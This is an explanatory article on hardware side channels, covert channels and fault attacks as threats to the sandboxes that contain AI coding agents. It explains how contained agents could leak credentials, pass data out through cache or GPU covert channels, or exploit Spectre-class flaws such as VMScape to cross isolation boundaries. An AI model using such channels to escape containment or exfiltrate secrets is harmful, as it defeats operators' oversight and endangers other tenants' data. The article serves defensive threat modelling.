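# Hardware side channels and fault attacks as containment risks for AI agents

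## Isolation, shared hardware and three kinds of attack

Hardware side channels and fault attacks let one program learn or corrupt another program's data through the hardware they share, even when the victim's code has no ordinary bug. Work on side channels goes back to 1996, when the cryptographer Paul Kocher described how the time a computation takes can reveal the secret it uses. Fault attacks launched purely from software became practical only in 2014, with Rowhammer, a memory fault in which heavy access to one row of cells flips bits in nearby rows. *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017), a doctoral thesis, traces both lines of work.

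AI agents bring these attacks into a new setting because they can write and run programs without anyone reading each command first. The companies that run agents respond with containment, which means keeping an agent's code, and what it can read, change or send, within limits the operator sets. In a May 2026 account of its own products, Anthropic contrasted containment, which restricts what an agent can do, with supervising what it does. Most containment tools are software, and software limits hold only if the processor and memory beneath them behave as specified.

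### What a cloud sandbox shares

A coding agent that a developer starts from a web page copies a code repository, edits files, compiles the result and runs the tests. It does this through unprivileged programs, which have no administrator rights over the physical machine and run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment. According to Anthropic's *sandbox environments* page, a cloud session of its coding agent Claude Code runs in an isolated virtual machine that Anthropic manages. According to Mistral's *Sandbox environment* page, each session of its web coding agent has its own sandbox, which is not shared with other users and disappears when the session ends.

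Those promises concern the sandbox and leave open who else is using the server underneath. Each customer or workload on that server is a tenant of the same hardware. The agent's programs may take turns with another tenant's programs on one processor core, or run on it at the same time, since many cores handle two streams of instructions at once (simultaneous multithreading, or SMT). The tenants may also share memory chips and caches, the small fast memories in which a processor keeps copies of recently used data. If the work needs a GPU, several tenants may share that too. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* page tells customers not to let sandboxed workloads take turns on one GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them from each other.

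### Layers of isolation, from weakest to strongest

Some agents have no isolation boundary. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, reports that most users appear to run these agents directly on their own computers, though the evidence is anecdotal.

The first real boundary is the process, a running program with its own view of memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a table of the memory each process may access, and the processor checks every access against it. Processes on the same machine still share the kernel, cores, caches and memory chips. Operating-system sandboxes, which Anthropic offers for Claude Code on a developer's own machine, limit the files and network addresses a process can reach but don't change which hardware it shares. Some cloud services, such as Cloudflare Workers, run several customers' code in one process. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*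 (2026) demonstrated on the live Workers service that an attacker's code can end up in the same process as a victim's, which earlier work had only assumed.

A container bundles a program with the files it needs and gives it a private view of the system. Containers use few resources because they all share the host's kernel. This sharing is also a weakness, because a single kernel vulnerability is enough for escape, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on the container platform Kubernetes.

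A user-space kernel closes much of that gap. Programs use system calls to ask the kernel for resources such as files and connections. gVisor, the best-known user-space kernel, intercepts those calls and handles them in its own code, so none passes directly to the host's kernel. Claude.ai uses gVisor, according to Willison's (2026) summary of Anthropic's account. But gVisor is designed to protect against kernel bugs. For hardware attacks, its *Security Model* page refers readers to the host's own protections and acknowledges that "there is little defense that gVisor can provide".

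A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system, including the kernel. The physical machine and the software that controls it are called the host, and each virtual machine is a guest. The hypervisor is the part of the host's software that creates the guests, gives each one its own memory and intervenes when a guest attempts something that would affect the rest of the machine. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that leave out most of the imitated devices to save time and memory. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Firecracker to run microVMs, and it can start a customer's code in as little as 125 milliseconds. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs agents in Firecracker, chosen as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine. The paper also lists the agent sandbox E2B among Firecracker's users.

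That claim is reasonable for software attacks, but the evidence supports it much less well for hardware attacks. In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) ran known attacks inside and outside Firecracker on a server with an Intel Skylake processor, and found that the virtual machine itself added negligible protection. One leak worked between two Firecracker guests but not between two ordinary processes on the same server. AWS replied that extra measures protected its own services, but agreed that Firecracker protects against such attacks only when combined with processor updates and well-configured operating systems.

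A full virtual machine has the same kind of boundary as a small one, so its advantage has to come from how the provider allocates hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* sets out the rules for its standard rented servers. A fixed-performance guest keeps its cores and memory pages for as long as it runs on the host, so customers using these guests never share a core or its private caches. Some guest sizes do share the last-level cache, a larger cache that serves many cores. In the cheaper "burstable" range, two customers may use the same core one after the other, and the hypervisor clears the leftover state in between. Guests with private memory pages can still share memory chips, which matters for Rowhammer.

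Few providers of short-lived tasks can spare the computing capacity for this level of isolation. Switching off SMT alone can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%, according to a figure cited by Weissman and colleagues. They argue that outsiders should assume most such providers leave SMT on unless the providers state otherwise. AWS Lambda, which runs short tasks, does switch it off, though its customers still take turns on the same processors.

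The last layer is the dedicated host, a physical machine that only one customer uses at a time. It keeps other customers' workloads off the machine but does not separate the customer's own workloads from each other. An AI company that runs agents on the same dedicated host as its credentials or model servers still faces the risks of shared hardware.

### State that programs are not meant to see

These layers do so little against hardware attacks because they protect a processor's architectural state, which is the documented state that programs rely on. It consists of the contents of registers and memory, and the permissions that govern them. Microarchitectural state is the internal information the processor keeps in order to run faster. Intel's *Introduction to Speculative Execution Side Channel Methods* gives as examples the caches, the buffers that store address translations, the predictors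 of what a program will do next and the prefetchers that fetch data early. Programs cannot read this state directly, but it can affect how long their operations take, which they can measure. For example, data already in a cache arrives sooner than data from main memory.

Page tables, privilege levels and hypervisors guard architectural state. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) tested how well the hidden state stays separate. They built a tool that runs random programs on both sides of a boundary and checks whether anything about one side shows up in measurements on the other. They ran it for 88 machine-days on six Intel and AMD processors, testing the boundaries between guests, between host and guest, between kernel and process, and between processes. It found all six known leaks that their set-up could expose and four that nobody had reported. The most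 serious new leak, on an AMD Zen 4 processor, let one guest infer any bit of another guest's memory which that guest had recently used. No architectural permission check had failed. AMD has since issued mitigations.

### Three definitions and four cases

A **side channel** is a path by which a victim's data leaks, without the victim's cooperation, through effects such as timing. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also lists memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions among these effects.

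A **covert channel** is a path that two cooperating programs use to communicate although their operator means to keep them separate. NIST's *covert channel* entry adds the condition that the transfer violates the security policy without exceeding either party's access rights. This makes the channel hard to prevent with permissions.

The same hardware can serve as a covert channel or a side channel, depending on the attack. Intel's *refined speculative execution terminology* therefore starts with the term "incidental channel", which means any medium that carries information although its designers never intended it to, such as the state of a cache. If the attacker controls both what goes in and what comes out, the medium is a covert channel, and if the attacker can only read what comes out, it is a side channel.

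In a **fault attack**, the attacker makes hardware compute or store a wrong value instead of only observing the hardware. This requires running some component at or beyond the limits its makers specified. According to the 2017 thesis, software-based fault attacks arrived late because it is considerably harder to push a component that far with software alone. Older fault attacks used voltage, heat or light and required physical access.

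Four short cases show where the lines fall.

A program that infers another program's encryption key from timing is using a side channel. AWS illustrates the principle with a password checker that compares a guess with the secret one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The checker takes slightly longer to respond when more of the guess is right, so its response times leak the password. The owner of the secret does not cooperate, and the attack doesn't corrupt any data in the machine.

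If an operator puts two agents in separate sandboxes and they signal each other by changing how fast a shared cache responds, they are using a covert channel. Both agents take part, and neither reads data it isn't allowed to read. A shared folder that the operator gave them for exchanging notes would be a legitimate channel, whatever they wrote in it.

In a fault attack, for example, a program deliberately flips a bit in memory, which changes a permission. The processor then enforces the altered permission just as it enforced the original, even though none of the software involved contains a mistake.

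*A programming error in the hypervisor lets a guest take over the host.* This is a software flaw rather than one of the three kinds of attack, because the hardware did exactly what the software told it to do. Such escapes deserve at least as much attention as hardware attacks. According to the gVisor page, bugs in the interface that kernels and hypervisors offer to programs are the most common form of exploit, though they are also readily fixed. AWS now uses formal verification, a mathematical proof about how code behaves, for the component that keeps guests apart in its cloud hypervisor. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of programming error, but it relies on a model of the hardware, so a leak or bit flip that the model leaves out can still defeat a correct program.

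Spectre-class leaks, which exploit work that a processor does on a wrong guess and then discards, fit the scheme less neatly. In Intel's terms, the last step of the attack uses a covert channel because the attacker controls both ends. The data's owner is still an unwilling victim, which is what matters for containment.

### Reading, sending and taking control

News reports and vendors use "breach" for at least three outcomes. An attacker may read someone else's data, send data they already hold past a barrier, or gain control of the host. Control of the host lets the attacker change anything on the machine, including the containment.

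Side channels let an attacker read data. The AMD leak above is about as severe as they get. By repeating it, one guest could recover whole ranges of another guest's memory, but the leak gave it no way to change that memory. An attacker can gain control indirectly if the stolen data includes a password or an access key, and the extent of that control depends on what the credential gives access to. Weissman and colleagues distinguish attacks on other users from attacks on the host, but in both the attacker mainly gains information, and reading the host's memory does not by itself let a guest escape onto the host.

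A covert channel lets two cooperating programs communicate, but it doesn't give them access to any secrets that neither could already read. Covert channels are a minor worry for an ordinary cloud customer, because a hostile program that can already read the customer's data usually has easier ways to send it out. They may matter more to an AI operator. A common design lets an agent read sensitive material but cuts off its network access, and a covert channel to a second program with a network connection would let the agent send that material out anyway.

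Of the three kinds of attack, only fault attacks can lead directly to control of the host. The 2017 thesis describes attackers using them to take over an entire system from an unprivileged or even sandboxed program. Fault attacks can also expose data. NIST's *rowhammer attack* entry defines the attack by its ability to reveal secrets held in memory cells. Many bit flips do neither and only corrupt data or crash a program. A hypervisor bug can produce any of these outcomes, depending on the bug.

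### What nearly all of these attacks need

The attacker has to run code on the machine but doesn't need physical access or, in most cases, special privileges. According to the NIST entry on Rowhammer, an ordinary process on the same machine as the victim is enough. A coding agent can already run code there because that is its job, while a human intruder would first have to rent access or break in. The usual first defence, keeping attackers from running code on the machine, is therefore missing.

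The attacker also has to share the right component with the target, and being in the same data centre is not enough. Depending on the attack, that component may be the core, the last-level cache, the memory chips or the GPU. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025), a study of how attackers come to share a machine with a chosen victim, calls this sharing an important and common prerequisite. It traces the subject back to experiments on AWS by Ristenpart and colleagues, who launched many virtual machines until some ran on the same physical machine as a target. An agent may not be able to do the same, since its operator decides where it runs and how many sandboxes it gets. But an operator that runs several of its agents on the same hardware may supply the shared component itself.

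Finally, the particular hardware must have the flaw, and the flaw must still be unpatched. Oleksenko and colleagues told the processor makers about their four leaks in June 2024, and fixes for the serious ones went out while the work was still secret. Their paper was accepted for a 2025 conference, but the embargo delayed its publication there until 2026. Operators who installed the updates promptly had closed the leak between guests before most attackers could have heard of it. AMD does not plan to fix two of the four leaks, because the information they expose is not sensitive. Patches can also be faulty, and the same tests reproduced six known defects in earlier ones. Some timing differences don't count as flaws to the manufacturer because they come from a cache working as intended, and no update will remove them.

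Even when all three conditions are met, an attack may fail on a busy server because other programs disturb the measurements. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga, Geimer and a fourth colleague, 2026) reviews 83 papers from leading conferences between 2014 and 2024, which together describe 147 side-channel and 71 covert-channel attacks. It excludes papers devoted purely to Spectre-class leaks. Of the papers where the question applied, 37% did not measure how such noise affected the attack, and about a fifth tested it on a single platform. Only nine of the 83 tested a separate GPU, the component AI data centres depend on most.

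## Hidden signals and leaks through shared caches

A processor's caches can hold only a small part of the data that a machine's programs are using. When one program fetches new data, it pushes out older data, some of which may belong to another program. That second program then waits slightly longer when it next needs the data. A program can therefore detect some of another program's activity by timing its own work, without reading any of the other program's memory. When two programs use the same stored data, one program's fetch instead makes the other's faster.

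Operating systems produce a similar effect when they keep recently read files in main memory, in the page cache, so that programs don't have to wait for the disk. In *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that code in one sandbox could tell from timing alone which files another had recently read. This worked across ordinary containers, gVisor and full virtual machines, as long as the host cached the same files for both sandboxes. Sandboxes often share cached files when they start from the same image, the template that holds their programs and libraries. In a test on a WordPress site and its database, the researchers could tell several user and administrator actions apart, though only coarsely. The signal weakened or vanished when each sandbox had its own storage device or bypassed the host's cache. For this leak, an operator's storage set-up therefore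 matters more than its choice between containers and virtual machines.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program written by someone else. The confinement problem is how to let that program run while preventing it from passing the data to anyone except the customer. Wrong answers give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign. An AI agent working on confidential files is in much the same position as Lampson's service.

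Lampson listed several ways the service could leak the data to its owner. It could save the data in a file for its owner to collect, send its owner a message, or encode a few bits in the bill for its work. It could also vary its load on the machine to change the speed of another program running at the same time. Lampson called routes like this last one "covert channels", meaning routes that nobody had intended for sending information. Later writers use the term more widely and include some leaks through stored data.

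He also saw that noise would not close such a channel. If the program has any effect on the machine, however small, a suitable encoding can get information through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

Total isolation, in which the confined program never calls any other program, was one sure remedy, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. The system could instead force the program's visible load to follow a pattern the customer had set, for example by slowing the program down. He expected this to be inefficient, so for customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested limiting how much information the channel could carry.

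### Co-residence in a commercial cloud

Cloud computing made it routine for strangers' programs to share a server. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) used ordinary customer accounts on Amazon's EC2 to test whether an attacker could run a program on the same server as a chosen victim, and what the attacker could learn there.

An attacker who launched 20 virtual machines against a particular, recently started target had about a 40% chance of landing one on the same server. The odds were no worse when the attacker started two days after the victim. Launching machines without a particular target worked less well. Over 18 days, 1,785 virtual machines landed on only 78 physical servers, which also hosted 141 of 1,686 public web servers, or 8.4%.

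The leaks were modest. On live EC2 servers, the load on the cache rose with the number of web requests to a neighbouring virtual machine, so an attacker might estimate how much traffic a competitor's site received. On their own, otherwise idle test machine, the researchers also detected when a neighbour typed, missing 5% of keystrokes. Keystroke timing can help an attacker guess a password. They recovered no encryption keys. Earlier researchers had stolen keys through caches shared by processes on one machine, but Ristenpart and colleagues knew of no published case between virtual machines.

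The researchers did get covert channels working between virtual machines on the live service. A channel through the cache carried about 0.2 bits a second, one based on competition for the path to memory carried 0.006, and one based on competition for the hard disk carried 0.0005. They had not tried to speed up the last two.

### Why a willing sender makes the difference

A side-channel attacker depends on what the victim happens to do. The victim's activity must vary with the secret, and the attacker must be watching when it does. Careful programmers can remove much of that variation. For example, AWS balances the timing of its encryption library s2n-tls and uses formal proofs to check that secrets have a negligible influence on that timing.

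Precautions of that kind don't stop a covert channel, because the sender varies its activity on purpose. It can choose a strong signal, repeat it and add error correction, and it doesn't need a flaw in anyone's software. The 2009 results fit this pattern, since the covert channels worked on the live cloud while the keystroke attack worked only in the laboratory.

Ristenpart and colleagues noted that covert channels become significant where sandboxes forbid programs to communicate. Such channels therefore matter to an operator that uses sandboxes to keep its agents apart. Agents don't need a hardware channel if an easier route exists. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately but communicated through a shared software service. Blocking software routes like this one would still leave hardware channels available.

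### How much a noisy channel carries

Information theory sets an upper limit on what a noisy channel can carry. Suppose a sender transmits R raw bits a second, and each bit has the same independent chance p of arriving flipped. The capacity C, in bits a second, is then

C = R[1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

The bracket gives the share of the raw rate that remains after the best possible error correction. It equals 1 when no bits flip and 0 when half of them do, because the received bits are then no better than random guesses.

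In an example with invented numbers, a channel sends 1,000 raw bits a second and 10% of them are wrong. The two logarithmic terms come to −0.332 and −0.137, so the bracket is 0.531 and the channel carries about 531 useful bits a second. This is less than 900 because the receiver doesn't know which 100 bits are wrong, so the sender has to use part of its rate for error correction. At 531 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key would take about half a second to send, and a terabyte, enough for an AI model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, would take about 477 years.

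More noise would do little to protect the key. With a 40% error rate, the same hypothetical channel would still carry about 29 bits a second, enough to leak the key in nine seconds.

Real channels vary widely in speed. *NVBleed* (2025) reports 70.59 kilobits a second with 4.78% errors over the links between GPUs on a Google Cloud machine, with both programs inside one virtual machine. The formula converts this to roughly 51 kilobits a second, but the estimate is rough because the paper's error rate also counts lost and added bits, which the formula ignores. The table compares this channel with the invented one and the three from 2009, whose rates it treats as error-free.

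| Channel | Bits a second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk, EC2 (Ristenpart and colleagues) | 0.0005 | 6 days | 507 million years |
| Path to memory, EC2 (same study) | 0.006 | 12 hours | 42 million years |
| Cache, EC2 (same study) | 0.2 | 21 minutes | 1.3 million years |
| Invented example | 531 | 0.5 seconds | 477 years |
| GPU links, Google Cloud (*NVBleed*) | about 51,000 | 5 milliseconds | 5 years |

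Rate limits therefore protect large files but do little for short secrets. Even the slowest channel in the table would leak a key in under a week. To stop a 256-bit key from leaking in full for a year, an operator would have to limit the channel to about one bit every 34 hours. Plenty of valuable material falls between these sizes. At 531 bits a second, for example, a megabyte of text would leak in about four hours.

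The protection for large files also depends on enforcing a limit. Fayolle and colleagues cite a cache channel, designed for clouds, that carried tens of kilobytes a second with no observed errors in a realistic setting. Sending a terabyte would take about three years at ten kilobytes a second and months at higher rates.

Headline rates should be read with some care, though. The same review found an average of 5.72 benchmarking flaws per attack paper, out of the 19 kinds it looked for. Some papers reported no error rate, and those that did defined it in different ways. The error rate can change a result a great deal, since by the formula a channel with 20% errors carries only about 28% of its raw rate.

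### Noise, scheduling and placement

Cloud providers have long doubted that cache attacks work outside a laboratory. According to *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), they particularly question whether an attacker can reach the victim's server and then overcome the noise there.

Noise from background activity in the cloud defeated the older methods. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, measured it on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' containers on demand. Background activity touched a given part of the last-level cache 11.5 times a millisecond, compared with 0.29 times on a quiet machine in their laboratory. With the older methods, an essential preparatory step succeeded 97% to 99% of the time in the laboratory but only 3% to 56% of the time in the cloud.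 Waiting for a quiet moment didn't help, because the results were much the same between three and five in the morning.

The researchers then developed methods that tolerated the noise. They attacked a container that was producing digital signatures, each of which uses a secret one-time number. In the median case they recovered 81% of that number's bits, after an average of 19 seconds on the same server. This is strong evidence that noise does not make such attacks impractical, but the conditions favoured the attacker, who could trigger the signature software by sending requests and exploit a known weakness in it. The servers used two related generations of Intel processor. Zhao and colleagues believe other clouds may be vulnerable too, but they demonstrated the attack on Google's.

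Noise can even work in an attacker's favour. Abudraham and colleagues found that interference from unrelated programs sometimes made the page-cache signal stronger.

Scheduling is a separate difficulty, because a cloud may move programs between cores or shut them down before an attack has finished. In 2009, EC2 moved virtual machines among a server's four cores. Ristenpart and colleagues estimated that their keystroke attack would work there only about a quarter of the time, when attacker and victim happened to share a core. Some of today's on-demand services stop a customer's task after 10 to 15 minutes, and Cloud Run stops it after an hour at most. An attack that takes 19 seconds fits within any of these limits, but the fastest of the older methods would have needed between 14 minutes and 15 hours for preparation alone, depending on what the attacker already knew.

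AWS notes that most processor side channels to date have relied on sharing a core with the victim, but the Cloud Run attack used the last-level cache and didn't need to share a core. On a typical two-processor Intel server at AWS, a guest half the largest size has one processor's last-level cache to itself.

Placement is the weakest of the three objections, at least for an attacker who can start many containers. Providers closed some of the routes that the 2009 study used. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) found that the old ways of checking whether two virtual machines shared a server no longer worked. Even so, it found reaching a victim's server "surprisingly simple and cheap" on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

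Data centres have grown since then, and on-demand services give customers less say over where their programs run. In *Everywhere All at Once*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested three of Cloud Run's American data centres and always managed to share a server with at least one of the victim's containers. They shared servers with between 61% and 100% of the victim's containers, depending on the data centre and the victim's account, so they would probably have reached even a victim with a single container. In the largest data centre, the attacker's containers occupied 904 of at least 1,702 servers at once, for an estimated $23. The researchers told Google in August 2023, and Google classed the finding as an abuse risk.

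*Bit of a Close Talker* has since shown that containers from different accounts can also be placed on the same host in Microsoft's Azure Functions. A dedicated host avoids the problem, but the cheapest ones from AWS and Azure cost $323 and $444 a month, more than ten times the cost of running the same workload on demand.

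## Spectre-class leaks across virtual machines

Software leaks almost nothing through cache timing if its activity never varies with its secrets. This precaution doesn't stop Spectre-class leaks, which let an attacker read the contents of memory, including data that the victim is only storing. An attacker can exploit some of these leaks from inside a virtual machine.

### Speculative execution and what it leaves behind

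A processor can carry out hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one item from main memory. Programs often reach a point where the next step depends on such an item, for example a check on whether a user has permission. While the item is being fetched, the processor predicts the outcome, usually from what happened at the same point before, and carries on along the predicted path. This is called speculative execution, and it saves time when the prediction is correct. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

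Registers and memory then look as though the wrong path had never run. But as *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* explains, the cache can still hold data that a correct run of the program would never have touched. Designers had long treated such leftovers as harmless because cache contents affect a program's speed and not its results.

A processor's fetches on a wrongly predicted path become harmful when they depend on a secret. By timing later operations, an attacker can work out what the processor fetched and so learn something about the secret, often one bit at a time.

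Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed together in January 2018, both exploit these leftovers but have different causes. In a Spectre attack, the victim's own code reads a secret it is allowed to read. The attacker only influences a prediction, so that the victim's code briefly takes a path it should not have taken. In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's code requests data it has no permission to read, and a flawed processor briefly uses that data before blocking the access.

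Meltdown and Spectre require different repairs. Meltdown was a mistake in particular processors, mainly Intel's, and later models corrected it. Spectre follows from prediction itself, which no manufacturer intends to give up because it makes processors much faster. Manufacturers instead restrict prediction with hardware features and software rules. Researchers use "transient execution" for any work that a processor does and then discards, from either cause.

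Most of the recent cases belong to a variant called Spectre v2. A processor's branch predictor records where earlier jumps in a program led and uses this record to predict which code will run next. Programs that use the same core can share the record, so the history of one program can affect the predictions for another. Processor makers responded by separating the predictions of host and guest, or by having software clear the predictor when the processor switches between them.

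### VMScape: from a guest into the hypervisor

In September 2025 Graf, Rüegge and two colleagues at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that exploits a gap in this separation. On many Linux hosts the hypervisor consists of KVM, which is part of the kernel and runs the guests, and QEMU, an ordinary process outside the kernel that imitates devices such as disks. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, existing protections dealt with the most obvious case of a guest steering the host's predictions but did not fully cover the host's ordinary processes, such as QEMU.

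In the VMScape attack, a malicious guest on an AMD Zen 4 host in its default configuration read the memory of an unmodified QEMU process at 32 bytes a second. The researchers needed 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes, to find and read a disk encryption key, according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* points out that earlier attacks of this kind often assumed the attacker already had malicious software on the host, which would mean the host was already compromised. VMScape needed only code inside the guest, which is where a sandboxed agent's code runs.

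QEMU normally runs as a separate process for each guest, so the attack exposed one process, not the whole host. That process can still hold secrets the provider meant to keep from the guest. Even when it holds none, the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page warns that an ordinary program in a guest may be able to use the hypervisor to attack the guest's own kernel.

SC Media reports that the attack read 98.7% of the data correctly but succeeded in only 43% of attempts. An attacker who could keep retrying would need two or three attempts on average. SC Media also reports that reading the key took 128 seconds, long enough to read about four kilobytes at 32 bytes a second. The attack therefore probably spent most of its 18 minutes on preparation and finding the right place in memory.

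A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so an attacker who already knew its location could read it in one second. Reading a gigabyte would take about a year, and a terabyte about 990 years. As with the slow covert channels, keys are at risk at this speed but the weights of a large AI model are not. This speed applies to one exploit on one processor and is not an upper limit for Spectre attacks in general.

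The ETH researchers found the underlying weaknesses on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and on Intel's Coffee Lake, but only their attack on Zen 4 stole a key. The Linux documentation lists more Intel processors: Skylake models without a later built-in protection, some Cascade Lake models, and Alder Lake and newer. Some generations in between, such as Ice Lake, are protected because they already use a software fix for an earlier leak that also blocks this one.

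The basic fix uses existing mechanisms to clear the branch predictor each time the processor passes from the guest to the hypervisor process. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing measures are enough on its processors, although three groups each need a different one. The researchers told the manufacturers about the attack in June 2025, and the main Linux distributions had patches by the time it became public.

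How much the fix slows a guest depends on how often the guest needs the hypervisor process. The ETH abstract calls the slowdown minimal in common scenarios. Linux Journal's *VMScape* puts it at about 1% for light workloads and 5% or more for those that use disks or networks heavily. In an unfavourable case, kernel developers found that the fix slowed network transfers between guest and host by 10% to 12.5% on a recent Intel server processor, according to figures published by LWN, a news site about Linux. A lighter fix that clears only part of the predictor's history brought the change to within about 1.5%, but it suits only some Intel models.

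### L1TF Reloaded: one guest reads another

VMScape crossed from a guest to the host in a laboratory. A month earlier, VUSec, a security research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, had used an attack called L1TF Reloaded to show a leak between two guests on a commercial cloud. The attack combined two old flaws. One was L1TF, a Meltdown-type flaw in older Intel processors that researchers found in January 2018. The other was a weak form of Spectre that let the hypervisor briefly read beyond the data it was supposed to use.

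Cloud providers had protections against L1TF, and the weak Spectre flaw seemed harmless by itself, but combining the two flaws let one virtual machine read another's data. The paper *Rain* attributes the leak to treating each flaw separately without fixing the root cause.

The researchers ran the test on a physical machine in Google Cloud that they had rented for themselves, so no other customer's data was at risk. According to SecurityWeek, they obtained the private key of a web server in a victim guest in 14.2 hours on average, though the abstract of *Rain* gives 15. They did this under noisy conditions and without detailed knowledge of the host or the victim. Renting the whole machine made the attack easier, since they didn't have to find the victim in a data centre first.

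A 14-hour attack would outlast any task on Cloud Run, but it would easily fit within the lifetime of an ordinary rented virtual machine or an agent that works for days. Attackers can also sometimes get around time limits. Cloudflare Workers normally allowed a task 30 seconds of processor time, but *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* describes keeping a single task running there for more than 20 hours.

AWS fared better than Google against the same attack. VUSec concluded in its disclosure report that the attack put Google's customers' data at direct risk, while on AWS it weakened the system without directly endangering customers' data. SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* likewise reports that the attack exposed only non-sensitive host data on AWS. VUSec nonetheless praised both companies for supporting the research and suggested that clouds with closed security policies put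 their users at more risk.

Newer hardware is the lasting fix for L1TF, because Intel removed the flaw from later processors. On older servers, providers still depend on software to stop the flaw from leaking secrets.

The WHY2025 conference talk *Spectre in the real world* (2025), which made the attack public, answered a common criticism that leaks of this type are not really practical. The critics have a point about personal computers, where an attacker who can already run programs usually has easier options. But a public cloud sells strangers the right to run code on shared machines, and a company that runs coding agents for many customers is in much the same position.

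### Branch Target Reuse and FP-DSS

Two leaks from 2026 concern boundaries other than the one between guests. The first affects software that generates machine code while it runs. Web browsers do this to speed up web pages, and the Linux kernel does it for small filter programs, including those that sandboxes use to restrict a process's system calls. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) reports that processors can keep a prediction made for one piece of generated code after different code has replaced it.

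VUSec built two complete attacks on the Linux kernel. On modern Intel processors, an ordinary process read arbitrary memory at 8 bytes a second with the standard protections switched on. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) adds that the researchers used a default configuration of Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, and took three to five minutes to obtain the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. It lists Intel, AMD and Arm processors as affected.

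The results for other software were less complete. In Firefox, the researchers demonstrated the effect on Intel processors and estimated a leak rate of tens of bytes a second, but a working attack would need more development. They also tested GraalVM, an Oracle product whose strictest sandbox has special protection against Spectre. GraalVM's own housekeeping erased the stale predictions before they could be used, but the researchers think better technique might overcome this.

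The processor makers replied that they already provide a way to clear the predictor and that software should use it. Linux and Oracle have deployed fixes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64508* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes how Linux now clears old predictions before reusing memory for new code.

How serious this leak is for an agent's operator depends on the kind of sandbox. Based on the published evidence, an agent that used Branch Target Reuse inside a virtual machine would read only that guest's memory. In a container, the agent would be attacking the host's kernel.

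The second leak, FP-DSS (Floating Point Divider State Sampling), is much less serious. It comes from the circuit that some AMD processors use to divide numbers with fractional parts, and it can expose data from someone else's calculations. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found it with TREVEX, a tool that looks for unexpected flows of data in finished processors without their design documents. They ran it on 20 processor designs from three manufacturers.

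AMD confirmed that the leak occurs with or without SMT. It considers the practical risk limited because only a narrow range of data can leak and sensitive code seldom uses this kind of arithmetic. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-54505* (2026), a copy of the official record, gives a severity score of 2 out of 10 and lists the EPYC 7001 series, the first generation of AMD's Zen server chips, among the affected processors. An operating-system update fixes the problem. The Xen Project, which develops another widely used hypervisor, released its own patch in April 2026 with its advisory, *x86* (2026).

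### What an attacker can do with a stolen secret

Like other side channels, these attacks only read data, so they do not by themselves give control of the host. A stolen credential may give that control, but the secrets read in these demonstrations differ a good deal in how much they would help an attacker gain it.

The disk key from VMScape is useless without access to the encrypted disk. The password hash from Branch Target Reuse doesn't give direct access either, because the attacker still has to guess a password that produces it, and may never guess a strong one. The web server's key from L1TF Reloaded is more valuable. VUSec describes its theft as fully compromising the website's security, since whoever holds the key can impersonate the site.

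Stealing a login token is worse still, because the thief can use it immediately. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* demonstrated this between two programs sharing a process on Cloudflare Workers. The researchers, some of whom work for Cloudflare, read a victim program's token at up to 12 bits a second with 99.16% accuracy. The best earlier attack read two bits a minute. At 12 bits a second, a 200-character token would take a little over two minutes to read. The victim program was the researchers' own, so they accessed no customer data.

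Until the token expires, its holder can do whatever its owner can. Using it looks like a valid login to the service, and no containment measure on the original machine has failed in a way that would set off an alarm. For an agent, the most useful secret on a shared server may therefore be a token for a code repository or a cloud account, rather than a key to the host itself, which would be rarer and easier for its owner to guard.

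Cloudflare has since used hardware to protect each customer's data separately within the process, limited what the processor can reach during work it later discards, and improved its detection of suspicious programs.

### Why fixes arrive one at a time

Each fix closes one route between two parties, and nobody has a complete list of the routes. A modern processor has many caches, buffers and predictors, whose details manufacturers mostly do not disclose. Protection requires clearing or dividing each of them at every switch between guest, hypervisor, kernel and process. In VMScape and Branch Target Reuse, the means of clearing the predictor already existed, but software did not use it when it was needed. FP-DSS is a leak in a component that existing defences did not cover.

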